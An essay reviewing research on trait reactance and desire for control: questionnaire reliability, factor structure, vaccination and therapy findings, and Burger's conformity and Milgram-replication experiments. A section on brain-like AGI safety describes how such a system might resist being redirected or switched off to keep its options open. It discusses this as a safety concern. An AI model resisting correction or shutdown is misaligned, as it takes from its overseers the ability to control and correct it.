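# Heritability and Individual Differences in Trait Reactance and Desire for Control

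## Reactance, desire for control and the question about AGI

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that one perceives as threatened or removed. Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966, and researchers have since used it to explain why patients ignore their therapists and why stern health warnings can backfire. Some people react this way more easily than others, and psychologists call a person's lasting proneness to it trait reactance. A related trait, desire for control, is how strongly a person wants to control the events of their life. Psychologists usually measure both traits by questionnaire. The origin of these differences also matters for AI, because if resistance to control is partly inborn in humans, designers of an artificial mind modelled on the human brain might be able to leave most of it out.

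Two employees get an email from their manager saying that everyone must write the weekly report in a new template from Monday. Both have seen the template and think it is fine. One had half decided to switch to it anyway, but she is the one who bristles at the instruction, while her colleague shrugs and downloads the file.

She minds being ordered to lay out her own report a certain way, because the layout was hers to choose until the email came. That is reactance, and it doesn't require a general desire for control. She may be happy to let other people plan the budget and the office move.

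Desire for control is that general appetite. *The desirability of control* (Burger and Cooper, 1979) introduced the trait and defined it as "the level of motivation to control the events in one's life", as quoted in *The Desirability of Control Scale* (McCutcheon, 2000). People can show it even when nobody is giving them orders. In a 1989 experiment by Jerry Burger and two co-workers, people who needed to give a blood sample could prick their own finger or let the experimenter do it, and those with a high desire for control more often chose to do it themselves.

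Believing that one has control is different from wanting it. According to The Open University's *What is Locus of Control?*, Julian Rotter coined the term "locus of control" for this belief in the 1960s. People with an internal locus of control think that outcomes depend on their own actions, while people with an external one think they depend on luck and other people. The colleague who shrugged may want control very badly but believe that no complaint of his would move the manager.

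A 1986 coin-tossing experiment, described in *Locus of Control and Desire for Control* (Burger, 2017), suggests that people who want control equally strongly can differ in how much control they believe they have. Every participant "won" 15 of 30 guesses, but Burger arranged for some to win mostly early and others to lose mostly early. He then asked how many of the next 100 tosses they would guess correctly. People with a high desire for control expected about 60 after early wins and about 42 after early losses. Those with a low desire for control stayed much nearer to 50, the number expected by chance, in both cases.

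### Brehm's theory

Brehm built the theory on earlier work about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Rosenberg, Coulson, Falco and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, trace the theory to two assumptions: people believe that certain behaviours are open to them, and they often want a behaviour back when something threatens or removes it. Researchers now usually describe the theory as four steps in causal order, as *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) does.

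Reactance starts with a freedom. The editorial *New Directions in Reactance Research* states that the theory assumes people believe they have specific freedoms, not freedom across the whole of daily life. The person has to know about the freedom and feel able to exercise it. An employee whose manager had always dictated the layout of the report would have had no freedom to lose when the email arrived.

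Next, something threatens the freedom. A threat, in Brehm's sense, makes the freedom harder to exercise, whereas a ban eliminates it. Ordinary persuasion is enough to count as a threat, and even a favour can arouse reactance if the recipient feels pressed to return it.

A threat to a freedom produces reactance, an unpleasant arousal that motivates the person to get the freedom back. Reactance grows with the importance of the freedom and the severity of the threat. Brehm also expected stronger reactance when a threat covers a larger share of a person's freedoms, or when nothing else would meet the same need, such as when someone loses their only food. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, researchers have done little to test these last two predictions.

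Finally, the person tries to restore the freedom. The most direct way is to do the forbidden thing, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. For example, underage American students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People may also encourage others to do the forbidden thing, or turn hostile towards whoever made the threat. The forbidden option often becomes more attractive too. The encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory* illustrates this with a 1966 experiment in which Thomas Hammock and Brehm let children think they could choose between candy bars and then threatened the choice. If every attempt fails, reactance may give way to a sense of defeat resembling learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect nothing to work.

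The employee who resents an order to do what she was going to do anyway has a close counterpart in an early test of the theory. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, ran female students at Duke University in pairs. Each student rated her opinions on 31-point scales and learned that she would write short essays on five issues. She also learned that the other student would pick the side, though she might be asked for her preference. The experimenters then handed her a note, supposedly from the other student, which always assigned her the side she already favoured. A third of the students got a polite version, "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you". The rest read "I've decided we will both agree with this", and half of those expected four more such notes. (For students who leaned the other way, the notes had "disagree"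 in place of "agree".)

Before writing anything, the students rated their opinion again. Those who got the polite note had moved 1.37 points further towards their own side. Those who got a single order had moved 0.27 points away from it, but the difference from the polite group could easily be chance. Those who expected five orders had moved 4.17 points away, a statistically clear difference from the polite group.

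Sensenig and Brehm checked two rival explanations. The three groups rated the bossy stranger about equally likeable and competent, which counts against the idea that the students just disliked her. The first essay concerned public money for church-run schools, and students on both sides of that issue moved away from their own position. Some therefore became more generous to the schools, which counts against the idea that angry students were punishing the schools by voting to withhold money. The experiment was small, with thirty women per group on one campus. The prospect of a whole series of orders had an effect, but a single order had almost no measurable effect.

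### A passing state and a lasting trait

Brehm's four steps all describe a temporary state that arises in response to a situation. The theory predicts reactance in anyone who faces a severe enough threat to an important enough freedom. The same person can also react differently on different days. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand, while in people who felt uncertain it aroused no more than a supportive message did.

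Yet the students at Duke did not all respond alike. Of the women who expected five orders, 63% moved away from their own opinion, as predicted, compared with 30% of those whom the note asked politely. A trait requires consistency, and one session cannot show whether the women who moved would do so again next month, over another issue and with another stranger.

The idea of trait reactance came largely from clinical psychologists, who wanted to know why some patients resisted every recommendation. On their account, people high in trait reactance see a threat to their freedom where others see an ordinary remark. Consistent with this account, Soveri and colleagues found in 2024 that a message describing COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory aroused more reactance than one describing it as voluntary, but only among people already high in trait reactance. Other researchers, including Brehm himself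 in a 2006 review with Anca Miron, have doubted that the trait exists in any useful sense. Rosenberg and colleagues report the objections that scores on trait questionnaires predict responses to threatening messages inconsistently and explain little, and that the questionnaires may measure only negative feeling.

Desire for control has always been conceived as a trait, and one proposal is that it makes people more prone to the state of reactance. People who like to be in charge would more readily take others' opinions as pressure, and would push back to keep the sense of having decided alone. Burger (1987), in *Desire for Control and Conformity to a Perceived Norm*, tested this on 71 undergraduates with an editorial arguing that college athletes should not have to meet academic requirements. Half the copies included a survey in which large majorities of students supposedly backed the plan.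 Among students with a low desire for control, the survey raised average agreement from 18.5 to 23.7. Among those with a high desire for control, agreement was lower with the survey (16.4) than without it (20.8), which looks like reactance, but this drop was not statistically reliable by itself. The follow-up test confirmed only that, among students who saw the survey, those with a high desire for control agreed less than those with a low one. Reactance could explain that difference, but so could indifference to what the majority thinks.

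### The statistical terms

Whether a questionnaire has caught a trait is partly a statistical matter, and a handful of terms recur in the research.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. In one of Burger's samples, desire for control correlated .46 with internal locus of control. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that the two measures share, here about 21%. Wanting control and believing that one has it are therefore related, but a measure of one is a poor substitute for a measure of the other.

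The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance of scores from their average, which is roughly the typical distance. In the Duke experiment, the changes of opinion had a standard deviation of about 3 points after the polite note and over 8 points among the women who expected five orders. Sensenig and Brehm attributed the wider spread to conflicting pressures on each student, since the note supported her view but also told her what to do. Lasting differences between the women could equally have produced it. Researchers also use standard deviations to compare effects measured on different scales. The shift of 4.17 points was a little over half a standard deviation of that group's opinions at the start.

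Internal consistency is how closely the answers to items within one questionnaire are related. The trial protocol *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media* (2021) lists items from a widely used reactance scale, including "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted" and "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". If both reflect one trait, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the other. Researchers usually summarize internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1, and many treat .70 as the minimum. A high alpha does not show what the items have in common, because a questionnaire that measured only bad temper could have one too.

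Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, often weeks or months apart. It should be high for a stable trait and low for a mood. Low reliability also makes real relations harder to detect in later studies, because random error in the scores weakens the correlations between them. If two scales each have a reliability of .70, the expected correlation between them is only about .70, even if they measure exactly the same trait.

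Factor analysis identifies a smaller number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that could account for the correlations among all the items. The items in the protocol fall under four factors: anger or frustration when choices are restricted, defiance of rules and prohibitions, resistance to other people's influence, and irritation at being given advice. If one strong factor underlies all the items, it makes sense to add them into a single score. If the four are largely separate, two people can reach the same total for different reasons, one because bans make him angry and the other because she enjoys an argument.

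### Brain-like AGI and the five premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system that can do everything human intelligence can do, and a brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind that would learn by the same broad principles as the human brain. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, expects such a system to have a reward function, the rule that determines which events count as good or bad for a learning system. In humans, on his account, the reward function is the set of innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and all other desires, including compassion, grow out of it. Learning alone doesn't produce goals. If programmers set the reward to zero for everything in MuZero, a game-playing program, it would make random moves forever. The programmers of a brain-like AGI could choose any reward function,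 and the wrong one would make the AGI callously indifferent to human welfare. Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how to write the right one. Because human learning often leads people to care about others, some researchers want to work out how human social instincts operate and copy them. If they copy only some human drives, a drive to resist control looks like an obvious one to leave out.

Differences between people seem to offer a way to do it. If some people are born less bothered by orders than others, then weaker versions of the drive already exist, and an engineer would only have to reproduce one of them. The argument has five premises.

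1. The questionnaires measure a real and stable trait.
2. Differences in that trait are partly genetic.
3. The genetic differences act through an innate parameter, meaning a quantity fixed before learning, such as the weight of one term in a reward function.
4. Designers of a brain-like AGI could find that parameter and set it low.
5. A low setting would make the system accept control.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so moderate doubts about each one greatly reduce confidence in the whole argument. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

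The distinction between disliking a loss of freedom, wanting control and believing one has control matters most for the genetic premise. Twin and adoption researchers have mainly studied locus of control, which is the belief about how much control one has. Genes could well influence that belief without affecting how much people mind being told what to do.

Genetic influence on reactance need not mean that people differ in an innate parameter, such as the strength of a desire for autonomy. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (2015) presents reactance theory as assuming an innate desire for autonomy and independence. Even if every human being has such a desire, it would not follow that people differ in reactance because they have different amounts of it. Brehm's sequence allows people to differ at every step. One person may think of more things as hers to decide, another may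 be quicker to hear a request as a command, and a third may anger easily at everything. Genes could act on any of these, and what people regard as theirs to decide must also depend a good deal on upbringing and experience.

As for the last premise, people accept control for reasons other than mildness. Some have given up, and some never thought the matter was theirs to decide. People also resist control for reasons other than reactance. Suppose the new template drops a column of figures that the employee's clients rely on. She would then have reason to fight the order even if taking orders did not bother her. This is instrumental resistance, which means resisting control because it would block some other goal. It could arise in a machine that has no dislike of control. Byrnes argues that a system with preferences about the distant future has reason to keep its options open, and letting someone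 else redirect it or switch it off would close most of them.

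## How trait reactance is measured

The argument about AGI begins with the premise that reactance questionnaires measure a real and stable trait. In 1989 Shoham-Salomon and colleagues tried an alternative to questionnaires. They coded psychotherapy patients' tone of voice, and classed patients as highly reactant if they sounded spiteful, uninhibited and active. *Don't Tread on Me* describes the later evidence for this method as mixed, and few researchers use it. Nearly all research on trait reactance therefore relies on people rating statements about themselves.

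### Three questionnaires

Merz published the first self-report questionnaire for trait reactance, in German, in 1983. It has 18 statements, such as "I react strongly to duties and regulations", and the answers add up to a total score. The German original looked reliable. The English translation looked less reliable, and its items grouped together differently from one study to the next, so researchers rarely use it today.

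Dowd, Milne and Wise designed the Therapeutic Reactance Scale (1991) for psychotherapists, who can give fewer instructions to a new client if they know the client resists them. The three psychologists wrote 112 statements based on Brehm's description of reactance and kept 28, including "I am relatively opinionated". The items form two subscales, one for behaviour and one for speech. In *Measuring Psychological Reactance in a Group Setting*, Marszalek (1998) gave the scale to 94 American students. Their average score was 11.6 on a range from 0 to 28, where higher scores mean more reactance.

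The Hong Psychological Reactance Scale is now among the most common measures of trait reactance. Hong and Page developed it in 1989 from an English translation of Merz's questionnaire, hoping to fix its faults. It has 14 statements, such as "I find contradicting others stimulating". Respondents typically rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), so totals run from 14 to 70.

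Liu and Wang (2019), in *Psychological Reactance Scale Development and Test of Its Reliability and Validity*, collected early reliability figures for all three.

| Questionnaire | Items | Internal consistency (alpha) | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merz, German version | 18 | .90 | .86 after 2–3 weeks |
| Therapeutic Reactance Scale | 28 | .84 | .59 after 1–3 weeks |
| Hong scale | 14 | .79 | .89 after 2 weeks |

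All three pass the usual minimum of .70 for internal consistency. The Therapeutic Reactance Scale has a poor retest correlation of .59, which means that people's first scores account for only about 35% of the variation in their second scores, taken at most three weeks later. The Hong scale's retest correlation is much higher, but over two weeks people may remember some of their answers. Hong and Faedda found acceptable reliability over six weeks in 1996, and Liu and Wang found a correlation of .86 over six weeks with their own questionnaire. Even six weeks is too short to distinguish a lifelong disposition from the effects of a difficult term at university.

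A trait should also be stable across settings, and Marszalek tried to test whether reactance is. He read his students a story about being marooned on a South Pacific island and had them rank ten survival actions, either alone or in groups of four or five. Some filled in the Therapeutic Reactance Scale before the task and others after. Average scores ranged from 10.7 to 13.3 across the four conditions, with no reliable differences, which Marszalek took as tentative support for a stable trait. The support is very weak, because by his own calculation the experiment had less than a 30% chance of detecting each of the effects he was looking for. Each condition also used different students, so even identical averages would not have shown that an individual student's score stays the same across settings.

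### How many traits the Hong scale measures

Hong and Page (1989) gave their scale to 257 students and found four factors, which they labelled freedom of choice, conformity reactance, behavioural freedom, and reactance to advice and recommendations. Hong and Faedda (1996) repeated the analysis with 3,085 respondents, cut the scale from 14 items to 11, and again reported four factors.

Both analyses used a method that forces the factors to be uncorrelated. This is a strange assumption for reactance, because someone who gets angry at restrictions will probably also dislike unwanted advice. In 2001 Thomas, Donnell and Buboltz let the four factors correlate, and the model fitted better. Later, Shen and Dillard put one general factor above the four, and De las Cuevas and colleagues, working with 354 psychiatric outpatients, preferred two factors, one for thoughts and one for feelings.

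The number of factors matters for any study that uses total scores. If the scale measures several traits, a link between high totals and vaccine refusal might come entirely from the items about advice, and people who get angry at restrictions might be no more likely to refuse than anyone else. A genetic study of total scores would have the same problem, because it would combine traits that might have different causes.

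Liu and Wang studied the three older questionnaires and then built their own for Chinese students. Its 22 scored items form six factors, some of which were only weakly related. Among 459 students, placing a high value on one's own freedom correlated only .06 with a tendency to argue against others and .10 with resisting other people's influence. Students who cared a lot about their freedom were therefore barely more argumentative than those who didn't, yet both factors add to the same total score. Other factors were more strongly related. For example, emotional opposition when freedom is under threat correlated .54 with resisting influence.

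Jonason and several co-workers have argued that reactance is one trait and that the extra factors come from bad items. Jonason and Herrera (2010), in *Trimming the fat reveals a one-factor construct of Hong's psychological reactance scale*, removed eight items from an 18-item version using answers from 240 people. A single factor described the remaining ten, and the short scale performed reasonably well in a further 266 people. But if researchers keep removing items that don't fit with the rest, they will often end up with one factor, whatever the questionnaire originally measured.

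Waris and colleagues (2020) ran the most thorough comparison in *The factorial structure of the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale*. They used confirmatory factor analysis to test 12 previously proposed structures on two Finnish samples (624 parents of young children and 518 people who answered a Facebook advertisement). This method checks how well a proposed structure reproduces the correlations among people's answers.

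None of the twelve factor structures fitted well. In the parents' data, six gave no usable solution, possibly because several of them had factors with only two items. Of the other six, Hong's original structure of four uncorrelated factors fitted worst. A one-factor version based on Jonason and Knowles's work, which left out four items, fitted best, but it met the standard for good fit on only one of four measures. It also fitted best in the Facebook sample.

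Waris and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis, which did not assume any of the twelve structures. They kept only factors stronger than those that arise by chance in random numbers, which left one factor in each sample. An older rule of thumb would have produced two factors for the parents, which may explain why earlier researchers found so many. Earlier studies had probably also treated five-point ratings as continuous measurements, which tends to underestimate how closely the items are related.

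The single factor accounted for 38% of the total variation in answers among the parents and 40% among the Facebook users. These percentages are lower than one would like. They imply that a typical item correlates about .6 with the factor, and that the rest of each answer reflects random error and whatever is peculiar to that item. But much of this cancels out when a researcher adds up a dozen such items, so the total can be fairly reliable even though no single item is.

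One item in the parents' version contained a translation mistake. The English item reads "I resist the attempts of others to influence me", but the Finnish version came out closer to "I am able to resist", and answers to it were almost unrelated to the rest of the scale. The mistake shifted the item from what people do under pressure to whether they think they can resist it, which is closer to a belief about control. Apparently people can hold that belief without being reactant. Waris and colleagues dropped the item for the parents and corrected it for the second sample.

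They concluded that researchers should treat the Hong scale as measuring one thing, but that the scale "could use some improvement". They suggested choosing new items that predict what people do when they lose a freedom, such as how avid smokers respond when an employer bans smoking during working hours.

Even the one-factor result may not hold in other countries. Stehlíková, Řiháček and colleagues (2020), in *Hong Psychological Reactance Scale*, gave a Czech version of the scale to 544 adults and found that none of the five earlier factor structures they tested fit the data. They proposed a new structure in which items reflect general reactance and some also reflect a narrower factor. This structure was the same for men and women but differed between two age groups, so a difference in scores between younger and older Czechs may partly reflect how they interpret the items.

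### Whether the questionnaires agree

Different reactance questionnaires rank people in only roughly the same order, although they should agree closely if they measure a single trait. Waris and colleagues report correlations of .50 to .58 between the English version of Merz's questionnaire and the Therapeutic Reactance Scale, below the .70 commonly recommended for two measures of the same thing. In a sample of adolescents, the Hong scale and the Therapeutic Reactance Scale correlated .50. A larger study of adolescents estimated the relation at .89 after allowing for measurement error, but the statistical model fitted the data badly.

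Random error partly explains why the correlation between the questionnaires isn't higher. With retest reliabilities of .86 and .59, two questionnaires that measured the same trait would correlate only about .71. The correlation of .50 to .58 is most of that maximum, which may be even lower because the English translation of Merz's questionnaire was probably less reliable than the German original. The questionnaires seem to share a good deal, but they are not interchangeable.

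*Therapeutic Reactance in a Depressed Client Sample* found no correlation between the Therapeutic Reactance Scale and another measure, Resistance Potential, in 98 people with depression. This is less of a problem for the Therapeutic Reactance Scale than it seems, because the items of Resistance Potential were so weakly related to one another that it probably couldn't have correlated with much.

### Whether scores predict reactance

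A reliable questionnaire can still fail to predict anything of interest, so trait reactance scales also need to be tested against behavior and feelings. The most direct test is whether people with high trait scores feel more reactance when someone threatens their freedom. For a long time, nobody could run this test properly. Brehm thought that state reactance was impossible to measure, so early experiments measured its consequences instead, such as whether the forbidden option became more attractive.

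In 2005, Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of what state reactance consists of and found most support for a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message. Researchers now usually measure the anger with four questions asked straight after a message. They still disagree about how to measure the thoughts. Some have coders rate what participants write down, while others ask participants to rate their own thinking.

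State reactance in this sense is a modest obstacle to persuasion. *Message Effects on Psychological Reactance* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found that persuasion correlated −.23 with anger and −.18 with negative thoughts. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies with 10,658 participants, notes that earlier results on reactance and persuasion were inconsistent. The measures are also still changing. LMU Munich's *Measuring Psychological Reactance in a Changing World* presents a new 35-item questionnaire that separates how people judge a restriction from how strongly they then want to overcome it. These findings don't validate the trait questionnaires, but they do mean that even a perfect measure of the trait would probably predict only weakly whether a message persuades people.

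Most evidence on the trait itself comes from studies of vaccination. Soveri, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Trait reactance as psychological motivation to reject vaccination*, followed two groups, of 199 and 293 people, who had filled in a reactance questionnaire before the COVID-19 pandemic. Those with higher scores were less willing to get vaccinated up to two years later. Because they filled in the questionnaire before the pandemic, arguments about lockdowns and vaccine passes could not have influenced their answers. A survey of 770 Finnish parents, *Trait reactance and trust in doctors as predictors of vaccination behavior*, found that parents with higher trait reactance trusted doctors less and were more likely to refuse vaccines for themselves and their children.

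Someone who distrusts doctors will be reluctant to get vaccinated whether or not vaccination is compulsory, so a link between high trait reactance scores and vaccine refusal doesn't show that reactance caused the refusal. Reactance theory predicts, more specifically, that pressure will increase resistance more in high scorers than in low scorers.

The experiment by Soveri and colleagues supports the narrower prediction, since the message about mandatory vaccination aroused extra reactance only in people with high trait scores. An American study, *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (Albarracin, Jung and colleagues, 2021), suggests otherwise. In it, 606 adults imagined that their employer either required a vaccine against a new disease or preferred it but left the choice to them, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were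 to get vaccinated.

People with high reactance scores were less willing to get the vaccine than people with low scores, whether or not it was required. But the requirement raised average intention by similar amounts in both groups, from 3.26 to 3.48 among high scorers and from 3.45 to 3.70 among low scorers. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant (p = .85). In an earlier experiment with 357 people, a requirement did affect high scorers differently when only 30% of their imagined colleagues had been vaccinated. Contrary to the theory, it made them more willing to get vaccinated, while low scorers hardly changed.

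An employer's requirement also gives people a reason to comply, because they might lose their job if they refuse, and this could outweigh any reactance they feel. There is a hint of this in the larger experiment, where high scorers felt less obligation to get vaccinated when it was required (an average of 2.98) than when it was optional (3.29). Low scorers felt about equally obliged, at 3.58 and 3.53. Perhaps the high scorers resented the requirement but planned to comply anyway. If so, trait reactance is a better guide to how people feel about being given an order than to whether they obey it.

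Results from therapy are more encouraging. Beutler, Edwards and Someah (2018), in *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, combined 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients. They estimated that outcomes improve by about 0.8 standard deviations when therapists are less directive with highly reactant patients, which is a large effect for psychotherapy research. The theory predicts this pattern, since the trait affects how people respond to pressure. According to Marszalek, a 1989 study using the Therapeutic Reactance Scale had similar success with smokers trying to quit. Highly reactant smokers did best with a small amount of negative advice, while less reactant smokers did best with plenty of advice of any kind.

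### Hostility and self-image

Sceptics can explain many of these results without referring to freedom, because the questionnaires may mostly pick out angry people. An angry patient, for example, might do better with a less directive therapist because there is less to quarrel about. Several of the Hong items mention anger or irritation, and Liu and Wang found that total scores on their own questionnaire correlated .41 with trait anger, the general tendency to get angry. Jonason and Herrera found that people who scored high on the short Hong scale were also more inclined to aggression. High scorers also tend to be less agreeable, but agreeableness questionnaires can contain items very similar to the reactance ones.

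However, if state reactance is partly anger, as the theory holds, a trait measure should correlate somewhat with anger. Liu and Wang's results suggest that trait reactance also includes something besides anger. Their items about valuing freedom correlated only .05 with trait anger, and those about making independent decisions correlated −.02. The Therapeutic Reactance Scale was also almost unrelated to anxiety (.06) and depression (.11) in its original validation, so it doesn't just measure feeling bad. The evidence on this point is weaker for the Hong scale, which does correlate with depression.

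The items about valuing freedom and independence are not open to the criticism that they measure anger, but they are also the least related to the other items in Liu and Wang's questionnaire. Anyone who relies on them to defend the questionnaire has to admit that its total score combines at least two rather different things.

Self-image is harder to rule out as an influence on scores. Someone who agrees that he finds contradicting others stimulating may be describing his behaviour, or he may just like to think of himself as a rebel. Stubborn people can also deny being stubborn. In the original validation, scores on the Therapeutic Reactance Scale correlated −.48 with the K scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which psychologists use to spot people who play down their faults. Dowd, Milne and Wise had expected a negative correlation and took it as support for the scale,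 because they thought reactant people were less guarded about how they come across. But it could equally mean that some low scorers are reactant people who hide it.

Comparing one questionnaire with another can't show whether a reactance scale measures more than how people like to present themselves. *Tendency to Conform*, a survey of 423 undergraduates, found that people with higher reactance scores described themselves as less conformist, but a student who likes to seem independent would answer both questionnaires that way. Behaviour is better evidence, because someone who only likes to seem rebellious would not necessarily do worse with a directive therapist. Marszalek mentions a 1995 study in which the Therapeutic Reactance Scale was one of the two best predictors of whether men finished a treatment programme for domestic abuse. Studies that link reactance scores to observed behaviour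 are still much rarer than studies that link them to other self-reports.

Highly reactant people may also be less likely to take part in long studies. The Finnish parents, who had been followed for years, scored clearly lower than the Facebook users, who only had to complete one survey. Waris and colleagues suggest that people who dislike restrictions may not sign up for a long study, though they also consider that parents of small children may be reluctant to admit to such feelings, or that the Facebook users were the unusual group. If high scorers do stay away, long-running studies will underestimate how much people differ in reactance.

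### The first premise

Reactance questionnaires probably measure a real and stable trait, though only in a modest sense. Scores on the better scales hold steady for weeks, and the Finnish results from before the pandemic make it unlikely that they reflect only a passing mood. The results from therapy would also be difficult to explain if the scores meant nothing. But most of the evidence for stability covers only a month or two, and the link with later vaccination is only indirect evidence that the trait lasts longer.

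This is not enough to support the argument about AGI, which depends on reactance being one thing that an engineer could find and turn down. Nobody has yet shown whether the Hong scale's general factor reflects a single dislike of being controlled, or a quick temper, a taste for argument and a high opinion of one's own judgement in people who happen to have all three.

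## How desire for control is measured, and how it differs from belief in control

Unlike the Hong scale, the standard questionnaire for desire for control doesn't mention anger. Its weakness is that it combines several kinds of control, including control over one's own life and over other people.

### The Desirability of Control Scale

Burger and Cooper published the Desirability of Control Scale in 1979. It has 20 statements, such as "I enjoy making my own decisions", and people rate from 1 to 7 how well each one describes them. According to the Academic College of Tel Aviv-Yaffo's *The Desirability of Control Scale (DC)* (2024), which presents a Hebrew version, five statements are scored in reverse, including the statement that other people usually know what is best for you. Totals run from 20 to 140, and the 453 American students in the original study averaged 100.5.

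The scale had an internal consistency (alpha) of .80 and a retest correlation of .75 over six weeks. These figures are respectable, but a long questionnaire can reach an alpha of .80 even if its items are only weakly related. With 20 items, an average correlation of about .17 between them is enough. The 14-item Hong scale's alpha of .79 implies an average correlation of about .21, so neither questionnaire has closely related items.

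Burger and Cooper found five factors, which together explained 50.4% of the variation in people's answers. Later studies in other countries found different numbers of factors. *Measuring the Desire for Control* (De Miguel Calvo, Martín Sanz and colleagues, 2013) reports four in a Spanish version, tested on 1,999 people with quotas for age and sex. *The factorial structure of the Desirability of Control Scale among Kuwaiti subjects* (Abdullatif and Hamadah, 2005) reports six among 387 students.

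| Version | Factors |
|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | general desire for control; decisiveness; preparation and prevention; avoidance of dependence; leadership |
| Spain | forecast; autonomy; power and influence; reactance |
| Kuwait | general desire for control; leadership; regard for autonomy; avoidance of dependence; decisiveness; attentiveness |

All three versions have factors about leading or influencing others, running one's own affairs, and planning ahead or paying attention, so their labels overlap more than the different numbers of factors suggest. The Kuwaiti analysis forced its factors to be uncorrelated, as the early studies of the Hong scale did, so it can't show whether one broad desire for control lies behind all six. The Spanish structure fitted its data reasonably well, but the scale was somewhat less reliable than the original, with an alpha of .74 and a retest correlation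 of .71 among 111 people.

One of the Spanish factors is called reactance. The scale includes two nearly identical statements about avoiding situations where someone else tells you what to do, and another about preferring to give orders rather than receive them. So part of the desire-for-control questionnaire measures something very close to trait reactance, which will raise any measured correlation between the two traits, whatever their real relation.

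The power and autonomy factors also need to be kept separate, because a man who wants to be left alone to run his bookshop can get the same total score as a man who wants to run the whole street. The first man would be much easier to live near, and the difference would presumably matter to someone designing an artificial mind too.

McCutcheon checked the scale twenty years after its publication, using two groups of adults from the Orlando area. Internal consistency was still adequate, at .78 among 94 people and .76 among 109. The worst item was about driving in a way that avoids injury from other people's mistakes. It correlated −.04 with the rest of the scale in the first group and .14 in the second, which is unsurprising, since almost everyone wants to avoid a crash.

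His best evidence came from people who knew the participants. The recruiters, who were teachers on a course he taught, heard a description of people with high and low desire for control. Before handing out the questionnaires, they named any of their recruits who clearly fitted either. The 30 people they named as high averaged 109.5 on the scale, and the 15 they named as low averaged 90.5, a difference of about one and a half standard deviations, although the recruiters had named only the clearest cases. The difference suggests that scores reflect something other people can see, not only a flattering self-image.

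A similar test of leadership failed. In the second group, recruiters named people they thought were likely or unlikely to seek leadership. The likely group scored 104.3 and the unlikely group 98.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. McCutcheon notes that, by 1992, Burger was describing people with a high desire for control as preferring privacy, and found no clear pattern in how they behaved with others. Desire for control may have less to do with telling other people what to do than some of the items imply.

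### What people with high scores do

In Burger's first experiment of 1987, survey results in favour of an editorial persuaded students with a low desire for control but not those with a high one. The groups had not differed when asked their opinions on college athletes about two weeks earlier, so an existing disagreement can't explain the result.

Burger's second experiment put students under more direct pressure. He first had 30 students rate newspaper cartoons for funniness from 1 to 100, and kept the ten lowest-rated, which averaged about 25. He then asked 40 other students to rate these ten aloud, half of them alone with the experimenter. Each of the others sat with three of Burger's assistants posing as students. The four drew lots for the order of speaking, but every slip had a 4 on it, so the real student always went last. The assistants gave the cartoons an average of about 70.

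Students with a low desire for control rated the cartoons 43.7 on average when alone and 73.2 after hearing the assistants. Those with a high desire for control rated them 49.3 when alone and a little over 60 after hearing the assistants. The assistants had less effect on the high scorers, and the difference between the two groups was statistically reliable over all ten cartoons but not over the last five alone.

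Burger ran a third experiment, with 55 students, to rule out the possibility that company simply makes cartoons funnier, especially for some people. He added a condition in which the assistants found the cartoons dreadful and rated them about 19.

| What the student heard first | High desire for control | Low desire for control |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings | 64.8 | 70.8 |
| No ratings | 49.0 | 46.1 |
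| Low ratings | 27.8 | 20.5 |

The low scorers again changed their ratings of the cartoons more, following the assistants' ratings both up and down. The mere presence of other people couldn't have caused changes in both directions.

Burger took all three experiments as evidence that people with a high desire for control push back against pressure. But high scorers in the third experiment still moved 16 points up or 21 points down to join the group, compared with about 25 points either way for low scorers. Reactance at its strongest would have pushed them away from the group, as the prospect of repeated orders did to the women at Duke. The cartoon experiments show only that high scorers conformed less than low scorers.

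The low scorers may also have had reasons to conform. Burger suggests that control makes people feel responsible and therefore anxious, and that some find it a relief to go along with the crowd. If he is right, some low scores could reflect a strong wish to avoid blame rather than the lack of a drive for control.

### Desire for control and obedience

Disagreeing about a cartoon is easy. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Burger put people in a much harder situation by repeating part of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments from the 1960s. Milgram had told people to give a man in the next room increasingly strong electric shocks for his mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but most people went on to the maximum of 450 volts.

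Burger stopped his replication of Milgram's experiment at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. Of Milgram's participants who went past this point, 79% had continued to the end, so Burger could spare his own participants the rest and still estimate what they would have done. Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, calls this the "150-volt solution" and thinks it could revive a kind of research that ethical objections had almost stopped.

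In the basic condition, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to go on after the man's protest, compared with 82.5% who went on in the comparable version of Milgram's experiment. In a second condition, each participant first watched someone else, actually Burger's assistant, begin giving the shocks and then refuse. Burger expected this to encourage refusal, but 19 of 30 people (63%) were ready to continue. The difference from the basic condition was not statistically significant.

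Participants had also filled in the Desirability of Control Scale. Those who refused to continue scored reliably higher than those who obeyed in the basic condition, but the two groups' scores did not reliably differ in the condition with the refusing assistant.

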